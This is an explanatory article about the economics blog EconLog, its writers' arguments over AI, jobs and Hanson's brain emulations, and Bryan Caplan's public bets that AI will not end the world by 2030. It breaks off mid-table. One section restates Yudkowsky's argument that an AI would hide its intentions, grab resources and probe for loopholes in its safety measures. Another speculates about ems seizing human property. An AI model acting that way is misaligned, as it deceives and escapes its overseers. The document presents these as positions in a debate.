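# EconLog and Bryan Caplan's bets on artificial intelligence

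## What is EconLog, and who writes it?

EconLog is a group blog about economics. Arnold Kling, an American economist, started it in January 2003 on Econlib (the Library of Economics and Liberty), a website of the American foundation Liberty Fund. Its writers, most of them libertarian economists, have argued there about automation, machine minds and the dangers of AI since the 2000s. The best known of them, Bryan Caplan of George Mason University in Virginia, has also bet money on his doubts about AI, first on EconLog and later in his own newsletter, Bet On It.

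The blog has always aimed at a wide audience. Econlib (2005) said it hoped to help readers including students, teachers, librarians and professors, from high school to Ph.D. programs, and promised three to six new articles a week. By 2012 the pace had risen to nine to twelve a week, and the *EconLog FAQ* recommended the posts "for thoughtful readers or for classroom use". Posts are usually short and need no mathematics. Readers comment below them, and occasionally a professional economist comments to disagree.

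### Who pays for it

EconLog is a program of Liberty Fund, a foundation that runs and finances its own programs, according to Econlib's *About Us* page. Pierre Goodrich, an Indianapolis businessman and the son of an Indiana governor, set up the foundation in 1960 and left it most of what he owned when he died in 1973. His widow added more, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Pierre Goodrich and the Liberty Fund*. Indianapolis Monthly's *The Pursuits Of Liberty* put the endowment at $378 million.

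It also paid its regular bloggers. In his August 2025 resignation post, *Farewell to EconLog*, David Henderson, one of the blog's longest-serving writers, thanked Liberty Fund as the organization "that funded me". When a reader suggested under the post that writers move to the newsletter platform Substack for the money, Henderson replied that he was earning much less there than he had on EconLog.

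### From Kling's website to a group blog

Kling was one of the first economists to write about economics online, starting in December 1997. Perry (2012), in *Economics Blogosphere Transitions*, dates Kling's first real blog post to 5 January 2002, on a site called Great Questions of Economics. A little over a year later, the site became EconLog and gained a comment section.

The oldest entries in Econlib's *EconLog Archive* are all by Kling and dated 26 January 2003. In one, "The Economics of Web Logs", he tried to work out what blogs are good for. He imagined people living on a circle, each needing much the same information as their nearest neighbours. In this model, bloggers filter the news for their neighbours, which provides some of the value of blogs.

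Caplan joined in 2005, before he had published his first book. Henderson followed in 2008. He is an emeritus professor of the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, and had worked for President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers. The three of them were the core of the blog for four years. In August 2012, Kling announced in *My Last Post* that he was stopping because he wanted to write essays instead. Econlib noted later that year, however, that he still blogged there occasionally.

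Scott Sumner, a monetary policy specialist who had become known for his blog TheMoneyIllusion, filled some of the gap. He began at EconLog as a guest in January 2014, and a year later Landsburg (2015), Econlib's editor, announced that Sumner was becoming a regular alongside Caplan and Henderson.

Caplan left next, on good terms. The Salem Center for Policy at the University of Texas had offered him a blog to run himself, along with several weeks a year in Austin. In *A Fond Farewell to EconLog*, dated 21 February 2022, he called the change "a natural move" and said that Liberty Fund had treated him extremely well. He promised one last EconLog piece on 28 February and said everything new would appear on Bet On It from 1 March. The last title under his name on Econlib is "Generalizing Huemer", dated 28 February.

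Henderson and Sumner no longer write for EconLog either. Both said goodbye on 25 August 2025. Henderson had been there almost 17 years and had averaged 24 posts a month. He said he was leaving because he has total control over what he writes about on his own Substack, "I Blog to Differ". Sumner now has a Substack too, "Pursuit of Happiness".

EconLog now publishes less often and has more writers. Econlib's archive lists 21 posts by 17 authors between 4 August and 30 October 2026. Jon Murphy wrote three, Joy Buchanan and Sam Enright, who contributes a monthly list of links, wrote two each, and everyone else wrote one. Henderson, Sumner, Caplan and Kling wrote none. A year earlier, 21 posts appeared in two weeks, from 15 to 28 August 2025. Henderson and Sumner wrote nine of those, so their departure explains only part of the drop. Pierre Lemieux and Kevin Corcoran, who wrote three each in that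 fortnight, are also absent from the 2026 list. On 25 November 2026, the newest post on Econlib's front page was still the one from 30 October.

AI now takes up a good share of EconLog, with four of the 21 posts about it, or five counting one about a town meeting over a data center in Michigan. Buchanan's October post was about prices in a world of AI agents that pay their own way. *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, which Buchanan wrote in February, had revisited a well-known 2019 essay on AI research. Alberto Mingardi, who directs a free-market think tank in Italy, wrote about AI and the Luddites, Walter Block contributed "Dump Trucks, AI, and Unemployment", and Paul Dragos Aligica wrote about liberty in the era of AI.

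### The slant, and the quarrels inside it

Liberty Fund describes its purpose as enriching the understanding of "a society of free and responsible individuals" and says it does no political advocacy or policy making. Goodrich used less neutral wording, saying he wanted the fund to help preserve, restore and develop individual liberty. Econlib's stated purpose is to advance "the study of economics, markets, and liberty". These aims probably explain much about who gets invited to blog, though they don't dictate what a blogger concludes.

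The blog had this slant from its first day. On 26 January 2003 Kling posted "The Case for Tax Cuts", which recommended an open letter by conservative economists as an antidote to a magazine he considered "interventionist". The next day he wrote about the sad history of rent control in New York. In 2012 Henderson proposed that the federal government let shops sell contraceptives over the counter, which would make them cheaper and quicker to get. Block is more radical, and his titles on Econlib include "Privatize Education", "End the Fed?" and "Minimum Wage Laws are UNemployment Laws".

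A regular reader of EconLog can usually guess which side a post on a new regulation will take before opening it, though Econlib's FAQ promised "objective economic analyses". Henderson wrote in his farewell that believing strongly in liberty, as he does, is different from letting that belief stand in for good economic reasoning. The distinction is fair, and his best-known EconLog series is the kind of work he had in mind. Over four posts, he criticized the reasoning in a 2016 report by Obama White House economists on monopsony (the power of a dominant employer to hold wages down), while crediting the parts he thought were good.

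Indianapolis Monthly reported that former associates of Liberty Fund, including the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, had accused the foundation of drifting into partisan advocacy. Their main target was EconLog's sister site, Law & Liberty, which had published more than a thousand items about Donald Trump. The board denied that the foundation had changed its mission or embraced a political direction.

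EconLog's writers share a philosophy but still argue with each other. In July 2021, Caplan posted "When It's Alright to Steal from Bill Gates: A Reply to David", responding to David Henderson. In the summer of 2025, Lemieux asked whether a constitution can limit the state at all, and a co-blogger replied in *Constitutional Tradeoffs* (2025) with a study of how constitutions are worded. The co-blogger pointed out that if the text is plain enough for ordinary people to read, they can see more easily when an official has broken it.

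In September 2026, EconLog ran another exchange, about why it is so hard to build anything in America. Michael Munger described local opposition to housing, power plants and data centers as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does best by holding out even though all of them would gain if nobody did. Every town wants data centers to be built, but somewhere else. Three weeks later Gary Winslett granted that this was "at times persuasive" but offered what he called a cultural theory instead. As in most disagreements on EconLog, the two men share a goal, in this case more building, and differ about what stands in the way.

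### Why they bet

Argument alone can't settle disagreements about the future, so Caplan used public bets, which are wagers between named people with published terms and outcomes. Between August 2020 and January 2022, he wrote or hosted a dozen EconLog posts with "bet" or "betting" in the title, covering the 2020 election, Elizabeth Warren, Donald Trump, climate shocks, a Nobel Prize and aliens.

Betting appealed to Caplan in particular because it counters social desirability bias, the habit of saying what sounds good instead of what one believes. This bias was one of his constant themes, and in a February 2022 tribute Henderson listed it first among the things he had learned from Caplan's blogging. A bet discourages the habit because anyone who backs a pleasant but false claim loses money. It also makes the two sides find out whether they disagree at all, since they have to name a number,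 a source for the number and a date.

Caplan's 2011 bet with Henderson about college shows how this went in practice. Caplan is critical of college, and in his book *The Case Against Education* he argues that a degree mostly serves to signal a person's qualities to employers. But he expected students to keep enrolling. Henderson expected many of them to stop, because he thought other ways of earning a credential would spread, political correctness would put people off, and eighteen-year-olds would grow wary of five-figure debts.

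They took their figures from a table that the National Center for Education Statistics publishes. In 2009, the latest year then available, 29.6% of Americans aged 18 to 24 were enrolled at four-year institutions. Caplan bet $100 at even odds that the share in 2019 would be no more than 10% lower, which meant at least 26.64%. They rounded that up in Henderson's favour, so Caplan needed 26.7% or more to win. If the government stopped publishing the series, the bet was off.

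The share had risen to 30.4% in 2019, above the bet's threshold, and Henderson (2022) conceded that he had "lost spectacularly". Caplan had misremembered the end date and thought they had another year to wait, so Henderson looked up the number himself, wrote to tell him, and published the result on EconLog in January 2022. Caplan posted about winning a day later. Henderson mentioned that he might have had a chance on figures for 2021, after the pandemic had shut campuses, but he didn't ask for credit, writing that neither man had been betting on whether college administrators "would go bonkers".

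The design of this bet is hard to fault. The terms fit in a short paragraph and cover the awkward cases, and the loser needed no persuading. The result is less convincing as evidence of Caplan's foresight, because Henderson had accepted even odds on a large change in a slow-moving number. Caplan would have won if enrollment had risen, stayed flat or fallen slightly. A reader called Dylan commented that the lesson from Caplan's record was that "it pays to always bet on the status quo" if someone will give you even odds, and that anyone betting against Caplan on a major change should push for much better odds. That advice is also relevant to Caplan's AI bets, in which he is usually the one betting that things will stay roughly as they are.

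### Which AI bets appeared on EconLog

Caplan published only one of his AI bets on EconLog, a 2017 bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the world would still be here in 2030. Yudkowsky is a writer who warns that AI is likely to kill everyone. Caplan made all his later AI bets, including the one on whether an AI could do well on his exams, after he moved to Bet On It in 2022, and published them there.

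People often confuse EconLog with Caplan's later blog, Bet On It, partly because his own website now hosts posts from both. Bet On It has since moved to Substack, and Caplan announced in *The Archives Are Open* that its archive now included all seventeen years of his EconLog posts, more than 5,000 of them. The originals stayed on Econlib. A reader who looks up the Yudkowsky bet today may therefore find it on Bet On It, dated five years before that blog existed. Caplan's posts up to 28 February 2022 come from EconLog, and those from 1 March onward belong to Bet On It.

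## What have EconLog's writers argued about AI, jobs and machine minds?

EconLog posts on automation usually start from economists' standard case against technological unemployment, meaning a lasting loss of work because machines do it more cheaply. Economists argue that machines eliminate particular jobs, but people move to other work and there is more to consume. Paul Krugman, who is not a libertarian, gives the clearest version in *The Accidental Theorist*, a 1997 essay for the online magazine Slate.

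Krugman imagined an economy that makes only hot dogs and buns, which people eat only as a pair. It has 120 million workers, and each hot dog or bun takes one worker two days to make. Then somebody finds a way to make a hot dog in one day. A hot dog with its bun now takes three days of labour instead of four, so the same workers can make 40 million pairs a day instead of 30 million.

| | Days per hot dog | Days per bun | Hot-dog workers | Bun workers | Hot dogs with buns per day |
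|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Faster hot dogs | 1 | 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Faster buns too | 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Output at the hot-dog factories is up by a third and a third of the jobs there are gone, but the 20 workers who left are all making buns. A reporter who visits only the hot-dog factories will think something terrible has happened. Krugman was attacking a book by the journalist William Greider, whom he accused of assuming that whatever happens in one industry must happen in the economy as a whole.

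Krugman argued that people would buy the extra food because selling twice as much also doubles their incomes. Spending does fall short in recessions, but he thought governments could usually fix that by issuing more money. Recent history also supported him. Since 1970, American manufacturing and service output had each roughly doubled, while manufacturing employment had fallen a little and service employment had grown by 90%.

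All of this depends on Krugman's opening assumption that labour is the only input. However fast the workers get, a hot dog with a bun still takes some human time, so there is always a use for 120 people. If a machine can make both, we can no longer use the sums in the table to work out how many people have jobs. People might still find work, because machines could be scarce and more useful elsewhere, but no employer would pay a person more than a machine costs for the same job. If that cost falls below what a person needs to live on, the wage will too.

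Krugman has since allowed for something like this. In *Technology and Jobs*, Krugman (2025) calls it "at least possible" that AI will be the job-killer people have feared for generations, though he is sceptical. He recalls that the economist David Ricardo changed his mind in 1821 and decided that machinery could harm workers. Krugman thinks Ricardo was far too gloomy about the very long run but may have been right about the early nineteenth century.

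### Four EconLog posts on automation

David Henderson (2017) made the boldest version of the argument on EconLog, writing that the "amount of work to be done in the economy is unlimited" and only the number of humans is limited. In response to the worry that robots will be too much like people, he pointed to women's entry into the workforce in large numbers. By his figures, the number of working women rose from 18.4 million in 1950 to 78 million in 2015, while the number of working men still almost doubled, from 43.8 million to 84.4 million.

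Henderson's readers found problems with this comparison. The American population had also doubled, and the share of men aged 25 to 54 who had or wanted a job had fallen by about ten percentage points. One reader noted that the economy took 65 years to absorb those women and asked what would have happened if it had had only six months. A worse problem is that the supply of women was limited, whereas a firm can go on building robots for as long as a robot is cheaper than a worker. Henderson's example can't settle a question from a reader calling himself Market Fiscalist, who asked which economic law rules out a world where robots make everything, including more robots, and the owners of capital stop hiring.

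The February 2026 EconLog post *AI, Technology, and Work* argues from history instead. The Luddites, who smashed weaving machinery in nineteenth-century Britain, expected it to ruin skilled workers. A textile worker in 1800 earned about £4,767 a year in today's money, and a skilled one now earns £29,000. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that automation would cut the working day to three hours, but Americans still averaged 34.2 hours a week in 2024. The post argues that people still work because time and resources remain scarce and people keep finding new things to want. When washing machines freed women from hours of laundry, many of them took jobs.

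The wage comparison covers more than two centuries, so it would show the same result even if weavers had suffered for forty years in between, which is roughly what Ricardo feared. Scarcity is a better argument. It explains why there will always be something worth doing, but not whether a person or a machine will do it, or at what wage.

Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, from May 2026, addresses that harder question. A master weaver is better than an apprentice at everything, including winding bobbins, yet the apprentice winds the bobbins because an hour of the master's time is worth more at the loom. In the same way, computing power that could be reading thousands of X-rays is wasted on a job that a person can do tolerably well. This is Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. It is correct, but it guarantees only that both sides are better off with trade than without it. It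 doesn't guarantee a good wage. The post admits this, citing a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* also uses comparative advantage, and claims only that well-paid human work will remain possible.

A lot depends on how cheap computing can get. The EconLog post argues that it is running into physical limits. The features on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart and the smallest possible transistor gate is 0.34 nanometres across, which the post says leaves room for only a 140-fold gain in density. That is wrong, because 140 is a ratio of lengths and density depends on area. The post's own figures leave room for a gain of about 20,000-fold. The post also reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model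 from 2022, fell 280-fold in two years. Chips shrank far less than that over the same period, so most of the saving must have come from other sources, and a limit on transistor size won't stop savings from those.

In February 2026, Joy Buchanan revisited Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which holds that AI methods that use more computation keep beating methods built on human expertise. Buchanan agrees that Sutton has mostly been right, and gives the example of AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go without human openings or strategy. But no known law of nature guarantees that AI will keep improving, and even advanced models still make things up. Buchanan concludes that AI won't end human jobs, because the errors persist and somebody has to watch for them. This is the weakest part of the post, because if Sutton is right, more computation will next threaten the jobs that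 exist because of today's errors.

Job data so far mostly support the optimists. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, discussed the evidence at Harvard with Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist. Zhao (2026), reporting on the event for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, put American unemployment at 4.1%, with no visible wave of mass layoffs. McCrory said that AI was so far doing more to make skilled people more productive than to replace them. But he was relying on usage data from Anthropic's own models, which may not capture people who have lost jobs to AI. He also described an extreme scenario in which labour's share of national income falls from 60% to about 45%, which could happen even with nearly everyone in work.

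Leukhina (2026), in *Why AI Advancements May Push Some Workers Out of the Labor Force*, a research post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, notes that unemployment has been rising in occupations where AI is more common, and attributes this to short-run uncertainty about a new technology. The national unemployment rate can understate the damage, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

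### Where Arnold Kling changed his mind

Arnold Kling, who founded EconLog, never thought workers could move from hot dogs to buns as easily as Krugman suggested. In his EconLog years he developed an account of unemployment that he called "patterns of sustainable specialization and trade". In this account, a job exists because somebody has found an arrangement in which people doing different work can all make a living by trading with one another. When a new technology breaks the arrangement, the workers can't move to the next one because nobody knows yet what it is. Entrepreneurs have to find it by trial and error, and many of them fail. Krugman's cure, issuing more money, doesn't help them work out what to make.

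This allows for long spells of technological unemployment, but people eventually find new jobs. Kling now writes a newsletter, In My Tribe, which regularly covers AI, and he published an essay on it in *National Affairs* in September 2025. Some of his older views have carried over. In an essay for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, he argued that even AI can't make central planning work. In *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*, he describes language models as finding deep patterns in data and being "only logical by accident", which is often good enough for writing software. He also resists thinking of a language model as a savant who has memorized an encyclopedia.

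The change shows in Kling's 2026 post *AI and the Economy*, about a bet that Freddie deBoer, a writer who doubts that AI will transform much, had offered the blogger Scott Alexander. DeBoer bet that the American economy would stay basically normal until February 2029, and he would win only if all his conditions on unemployment, output, wages and inequality held. One condition is that no official occupational category loses half its jobs. Kling thought this rash, since a tiny category might go from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Setting that condition aside, he gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but he expects that over six or eight years "many or all of his benchmarks will fall".

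So Kling first explained why displaced workers take so long to find new work, and now expects AI to push the economy's main statistics out of their normal range by about 2034. The two views are compatible, because if new patterns of work take years to discover, a technology that breaks many old ones at once should do a lot of harm. But the evidence he offers in the post is thin, mainly that some students he knows of were already using an AI tool that hadn't existed a few weeks earlier, and that these students would soon be "running laps around today's work force".

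In November 2026 Kling commented on a bigger wager, over whether American output per person will grow by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that he read the odds as four to one against, but doesn't report him taking a side. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which sets out the terms agreed in August, gives the same odds. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 on the growth happening, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. Output per person in some quarter has to be 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

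In Kling's account, Moll is risking $80,000, but his stake was $40,000 in the August terms. Kling also mentions two backers who aren't in that document. Either the bet has grown since August or someone has reported it incorrectly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they are "extremely bullish on AI" but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a baseline.

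Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is one of the extra backers on the side of slower growth. This doesn't contradict his book *The Age of Em*, which forecasts an economy that doubles every month, because he tied that forecast to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### The Age of Em

An em, or whole-brain emulation, is a copy of a particular person's brain that runs as software. In his 2016 book, Hanson supposes that engineers have learned to make ems by scanning brains, and he uses standard economics and social science to predict what would follow. Employers could copy one excellent worker as often as they liked, and competition among the copies would push their wages down to the cost of their hardware and energy. Ems would think so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year, and the whole era might last only a year or two on the calendar. With machines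 making both the hot dogs and the buns in Krugman's example, ordinary humans couldn't compete for most work and would live off their investments.

Bryan Caplan disliked *The Age of Em*, by Robin Hanson, his colleague at George Mason. His June 2016 review on Econlib lists ten objections, and Hanson answered all of them in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

Caplan's first complaint was that Hanson claimed to set aside the philosophy of mind but quietly took a side in it. The book calls ems the reader's "descendants" and says very little about the biological humans alive at the time, which makes sense only if ems are people. Hanson replied that this was a matter of language and emphasis. He said no one would want to read a book that kept replacing "people" with a disclaimer, and that not much happens to humans in so short an era. Caplan found this bizarre, and asked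 in a rejoinder on Econlib how happy these suddenly rich humans would be and how many children they would have. He had a point, but he wasn't neutral either, since he thinks ems wouldn't be conscious and would feel no more pain "than paper in a paper-shredder" (Caplan 2016).

Caplan and Hanson argued longest about what ems would be like. Caplan asked why employers who can choose whom to copy wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who never complain, and threaten the copies with pain. Hanson answered that the best guide is the few hundred most productive people in the world today, who are neither docile nor working under threat of torture. He added that threats seem to help only with routine physical labour. Caplan replied that the research on threats covers workers who are free to quit, while Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit and built him a bomb quickly.

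Caplan also argued that past slave owners often used rewards as well as threats because they couldn't tell how much a slave was able to do. A harsh quota would have punished many who were already doing their best. With ems, an owner could make a few dozen copies, find out what they can achieve under extreme pressure, and hold every other copy to that standard. The argument is ingenious, but it requires someone to monitor the ems. A reader, Peter McCluskey, calculated that a human who checks on an em once a day is checking once every three or four years of the em's life. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also objected that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either have volunteered, expecting decent treatment, or been murdered.

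Hanson read the economics of slavery at Caplan's urging and wrote up the results in *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias. He concluded that total control suited simple work such as rowing galleys and picking cotton, while owners gave slaves in complex jobs more freedom and sometimes a share of what they earned. He expected most em jobs to be complex, so he thought few ems would live under total control. He also wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South.

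The economic historian Bradley Hansen corrected Robin Hanson within days in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen 2016). He pointed out that Hanson's figure for the South was wrong, since slaves made up at least 25% of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had put the share of slave babies with white fathers at 1 to 2%, but in some interviews with former slaves as many as 10% said their father was white. Hanson had also suggested that credit market failures might explain why owners didn't turn slaves into debtors, but historians have described well-developed credit markets that financed slave purchases. The mistake about the South's population weakens Hanson's claim that slaves were usually a minority, but his argument about complex work doesn't depend on any of these points.

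Caplan was harshest about the monthly doubling, which would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. He called it the book's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate, because zoning, regulation and natural resources would get in the way. Hanson replied that someone could have said the same before farming or before industry, and that growth had sped up more than fiftyfold both times. Two cases aren't much to extrapolate from, but Caplan called one in a million a generous chance of monthly doubling even if ems arrived, which is extremely confident for someone relying on what he called "common-sense skepticism". The same scepticism is behind his later bet on world output with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

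Hanson's weakest answer was to the objection about retired humans. His "reasonable hope" was that ems would leave their property alone because both groups would depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replied that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing everything humans own, the risk would be around 40% per human year. This is close to the risk over a hundred generations, where the chance of at least one seizure is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. At 25 years each, a hundred generations last 2,500 years, which fits the millennia that ems are supposed to live through in one human year.

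The exact number depends on uncertain assumptions. Caplan gave no reason for choosing 0.5%, and with only a thousand em years to a human year, or 40 generations, the risk falls to 18%. He also assumed that the risk was the same in every generation, though an arrangement that had lasted fifty generations might be more stable than a new one. Still, he was right that a small risk per generation becomes a large one when thousands of em years pass in one human year. Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and didn't address the calculation. Caplan asked him directly whether it was wrong. Caplan didn't believe in the danger himself, since he expected ems to be docile, but he thought Hanson's description of them implied it.

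### Five random pages

Caplan had estimated that if employers would copy robot-like people and enslave them, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. Hanson didn't think docility mattered that much, and challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, and commented on 23 passages. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, which first ran on EconLog, he concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong".

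Hanson counted differently in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias. He set aside four passages: two he thought Caplan had misread, one where the dispute was over a word, and one Caplan had said he couldn't judge. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected twelve, or 63%. Six of the rejections came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. Without that belief, Hanson said, the figure would be 31%.

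Three of the seven passages that Hanson counted as accepted had drawn the comment "Very vague, but ok". Counting those three as wrong gives 15 wrong out of 19, or 79%, almost exactly Caplan's figure, though Caplan said he wasn't quite sure how to score the exercise. Hanson's 31% is also a little too favorable to him. Caplan accepted one passage, on ems leaving retired humans in peace, only because he assumed that ems would be robot-like, so without that assumption Hanson gains six passages and loses one. Both men were measuring how far Caplan agreed with Hanson, since nobody can check a forecast about ems until ems exist.

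Caplan did agree with Hanson about jobs. He wrote only "Agree" in response to Hanson's claim on page 336 that few ordinary humans could earn wages in competition with ems, and that those without assets, charity, government support or a talent for theft would probably starve.

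## What did Caplan bet about AI ending the world or transforming the economy?

Caplan has made two bets that AI won't wipe out humanity before 2030, one with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017 and one with Greg Colbourn in 2026. The Yudkowsky bet followed an argument on EconLog in March 2016. Caplan has also bet Holden Karnofsky that world output will neither quadruple nor halve by the end of 2044.

### The argument of March 2016

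The bet began with a 2016 Econlib post in which Caplan challenged people who are "selectively morbid". He named five forces that have worked wonders so far: industrialization, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration. Anyone can imagine each ending in catastrophe, such as hostile AI in the case of computers. Caplan thought most people choose a few of these nightmares on ideological grounds and dismiss the rest. He suggested starting from the very low base rate of true disasters, then asking how long the good run has lasted and how long people have been predicting doom from the same source. In his view, a long history of false alarms suggests that people are prone to panic about that subject. He told readers who were gloomy about everything that he had nothing more to say to them, "though I'm eager to bet you".

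The base rate is weaker evidence than Caplan made it sound. A reader called Koenfucius pointed out that nobody had the technology to wipe out humanity until a few generations ago, so humanity's survival through most of those centuries involved no luck.

On 29 March, Yudkowsky replied with four propositions and asked which of them Caplan denied. In plainer words than his, they were:

1. An AI can pursue almost any goal intelligently, so being intelligent won't automatically make it nice.
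2. Whatever its goal, an AI has reasons to gather resources, improve itself and hide its intentions. An AI that wants only paperclips doesn't hate people, but it can use their atoms.
3. AIs may well gain ability very quickly, end up far ahead of people, or both.
4. Nonaligned AI is therefore a critical problem that somebody has to solve.

He also gave reasons the problem might be hard. Engineers might have no second chance with a superhuman AI, just as they can't fetch a space probe back from Neptune to repair it. Such an AI might also search for loopholes in its safety measures, as a codebreaker searches for weaknesses in a cipher. On base rates, he said that if telescopes showed an asteroid heading for Earth, centuries of rising living standards would be no comfort. He believed he understood a mechanism by which AI would lead to disaster, but he knew of none for immigration.

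Caplan answered point by point within a day. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice, found the rest of the first proposition too full of jargon to judge, and answered "Agree" to the second. He rejected the third "at least in spirit". He thought Robin Hanson had won the debate with Yudkowsky about "foom", a sudden leap by an AI to far beyond human ability. Caplan added that he would be grateful for self-driving cars by the time his younger son could drive, ten years later. Driverless taxis did start carrying passengers in some American cities before then. He also rejected the fourth, since people aren't automatically nice either. He found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, but only because governments would make them so on purpose, and that scared him no more than the unpleasant governments that already exist.

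Caplan's "Agree" is hard to reconcile with that last point. If almost any goal gives an AI reasons to grab resources and deceive its makers, someone can build a dangerous one by accident. A reader, John, made this argument in a comment on the post, and another noted that every large computer program has had bugs. Caplan's position therefore depends almost entirely on the third proposition. He can grant that a badly designed AI would have reasons to do harm if he also thinks it will never get far enough ahead of people to succeed.

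Neither man had yet put a number on this forecast, and Caplan complained that Yudkowsky had written of a "possibility" instead of giving a probability and a time frame. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter, but said that nobody has good knowledge of when AGI will arrive. He said that if he had to infer his beliefs from his own plans, he seemed to be preparing for something 8 to 40 years away, or between 2024 and 2056.

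### The bet with Yudkowsky

In January 2017 Caplan announced that he had paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before 12:00am GMT on 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

Under the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote, Caplan would win even if an AI takeover left only a few thousand survivors. He would also win if somebody who controlled an AGI deliberately used it to end the world, but not if somebody built one and turned it loose. If Caplan dies, Yudkowsky owes the money to Caplan's heirs. If everyone appears to be alive, neither man can argue that an AI is deceiving them or that the world is a simulation.

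Caplan paid first because an ordinary bet on the end of the world can't work. As one of his readers joked in 2016, Caplan would collect if he won, but if the reader won, they would both be dead. Paying in advance lets the pessimist spend the money before the world is predicted to end, with repayment due only if the world survives.

Yudkowsky explained his side in a comment under the announcement. In 2016 he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars each, one that the computer program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not win the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky joked that he could exploit both patterns by betting Caplan that the world would end. He said the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but added that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

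The range Yudkowsky had given ten months earlier runs to 2056, and most of it falls after 2030, so it would be a mistake to treat the bet as his forecast of doom by 2030.

Yudkowsky had accepted much steeper terms in 2008, when a reader who comments as "entirelyuseless" paid him $10. He must pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Leaving interest aside, that is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he puts the chance of having to pay below 1%. The bet is more revealing than Caplan's because it pays out only if such an AI exists, so it tests what Yudkowsky thinks would happen next.

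### Is it just a loan?

Money that doubles in 13 years grows about 5.5% a year (2^(1/13) − 1). This is a real return because the $200 rises with inflation. Caplan made the same calculation and called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since above that rate he could have doubled his money without the bet. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than doomsday.

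If Caplan could have earned a safe 2% a year after inflation, his $100 would have grown to about $129 in 13 years. His expected payout from the bet is $200 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the world ends and he gets nothing. This equals $129 when *p* is about 35%, so on this calculation he should take the bet if he thinks the chance of the world ending by 2030 is lower than that.

The 35% threshold applies only to someone choosing between lending the $100 and spending it now. Someone who was going to save the money anyway should prefer Yudkowsky's promise to a government bond, however likely the end of the world is, provided Yudkowsky keeps his promise. Both would be worthless if the world ended, but if anyone is left to spend money, the promise pays $200 and the bond pays $129.

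Yudkowsky's beliefs are just as hard to work out. If he could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 2% after inflation, he would have owed $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and he still wouldn't have had to repay it if the world ended. The bank loan would have been better for him whether he thought the chance of doom was 1% or 99%. But if he could only borrow elsewhere at more than 5.5%, Caplan's terms were better, and he might have accepted them without believing in doom at all.

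Scott Sumner, Caplan's co-blogger at the time, raised this objection on the day of the announcement, asking, "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" The one good answer he saw was that two prominent intellectuals were going on record with predictions in a way that people would notice. Without that, he wrote, "it's really just a loan".

Sumner was right about the money, and his answer is the best defence of the bet. Yet the public commitment is lopsided, because only Yudkowsky can be seen to lose. Caplan loses only if humanity doesn't survive, and then nobody will be around to say he was wrong.

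Caplan's 5.5% return also doesn't account for the risk of default. One reader, Ted Sanders, thought the biggest question was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another, Sam, suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his views on AI. A person who expects the world to end has little reason to save money for afterwards. If there is a 20% chance that Yudkowsky doesn't pay in a surviving world, Caplan's expected payment falls from $200 to $160 and his return to 3.7% a year. That difference matters little at these stakes, but with a million dollars Caplan would want collateral, and a pessimist who has to put up collateral can't spend that money before the world ends.

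### Colbourn, and whether pessimists should borrow

Caplan didn't make another bet of this kind for nine years. Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign to pause AI development, wrote in 2024 that he had tried and failed to interest Caplan in one. In April 2026 the two men agreed to a bet on terms similar to those of the Yudkowsky bet. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, spells Colbourn's name "Colburn".

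| | Yudkowsky | Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
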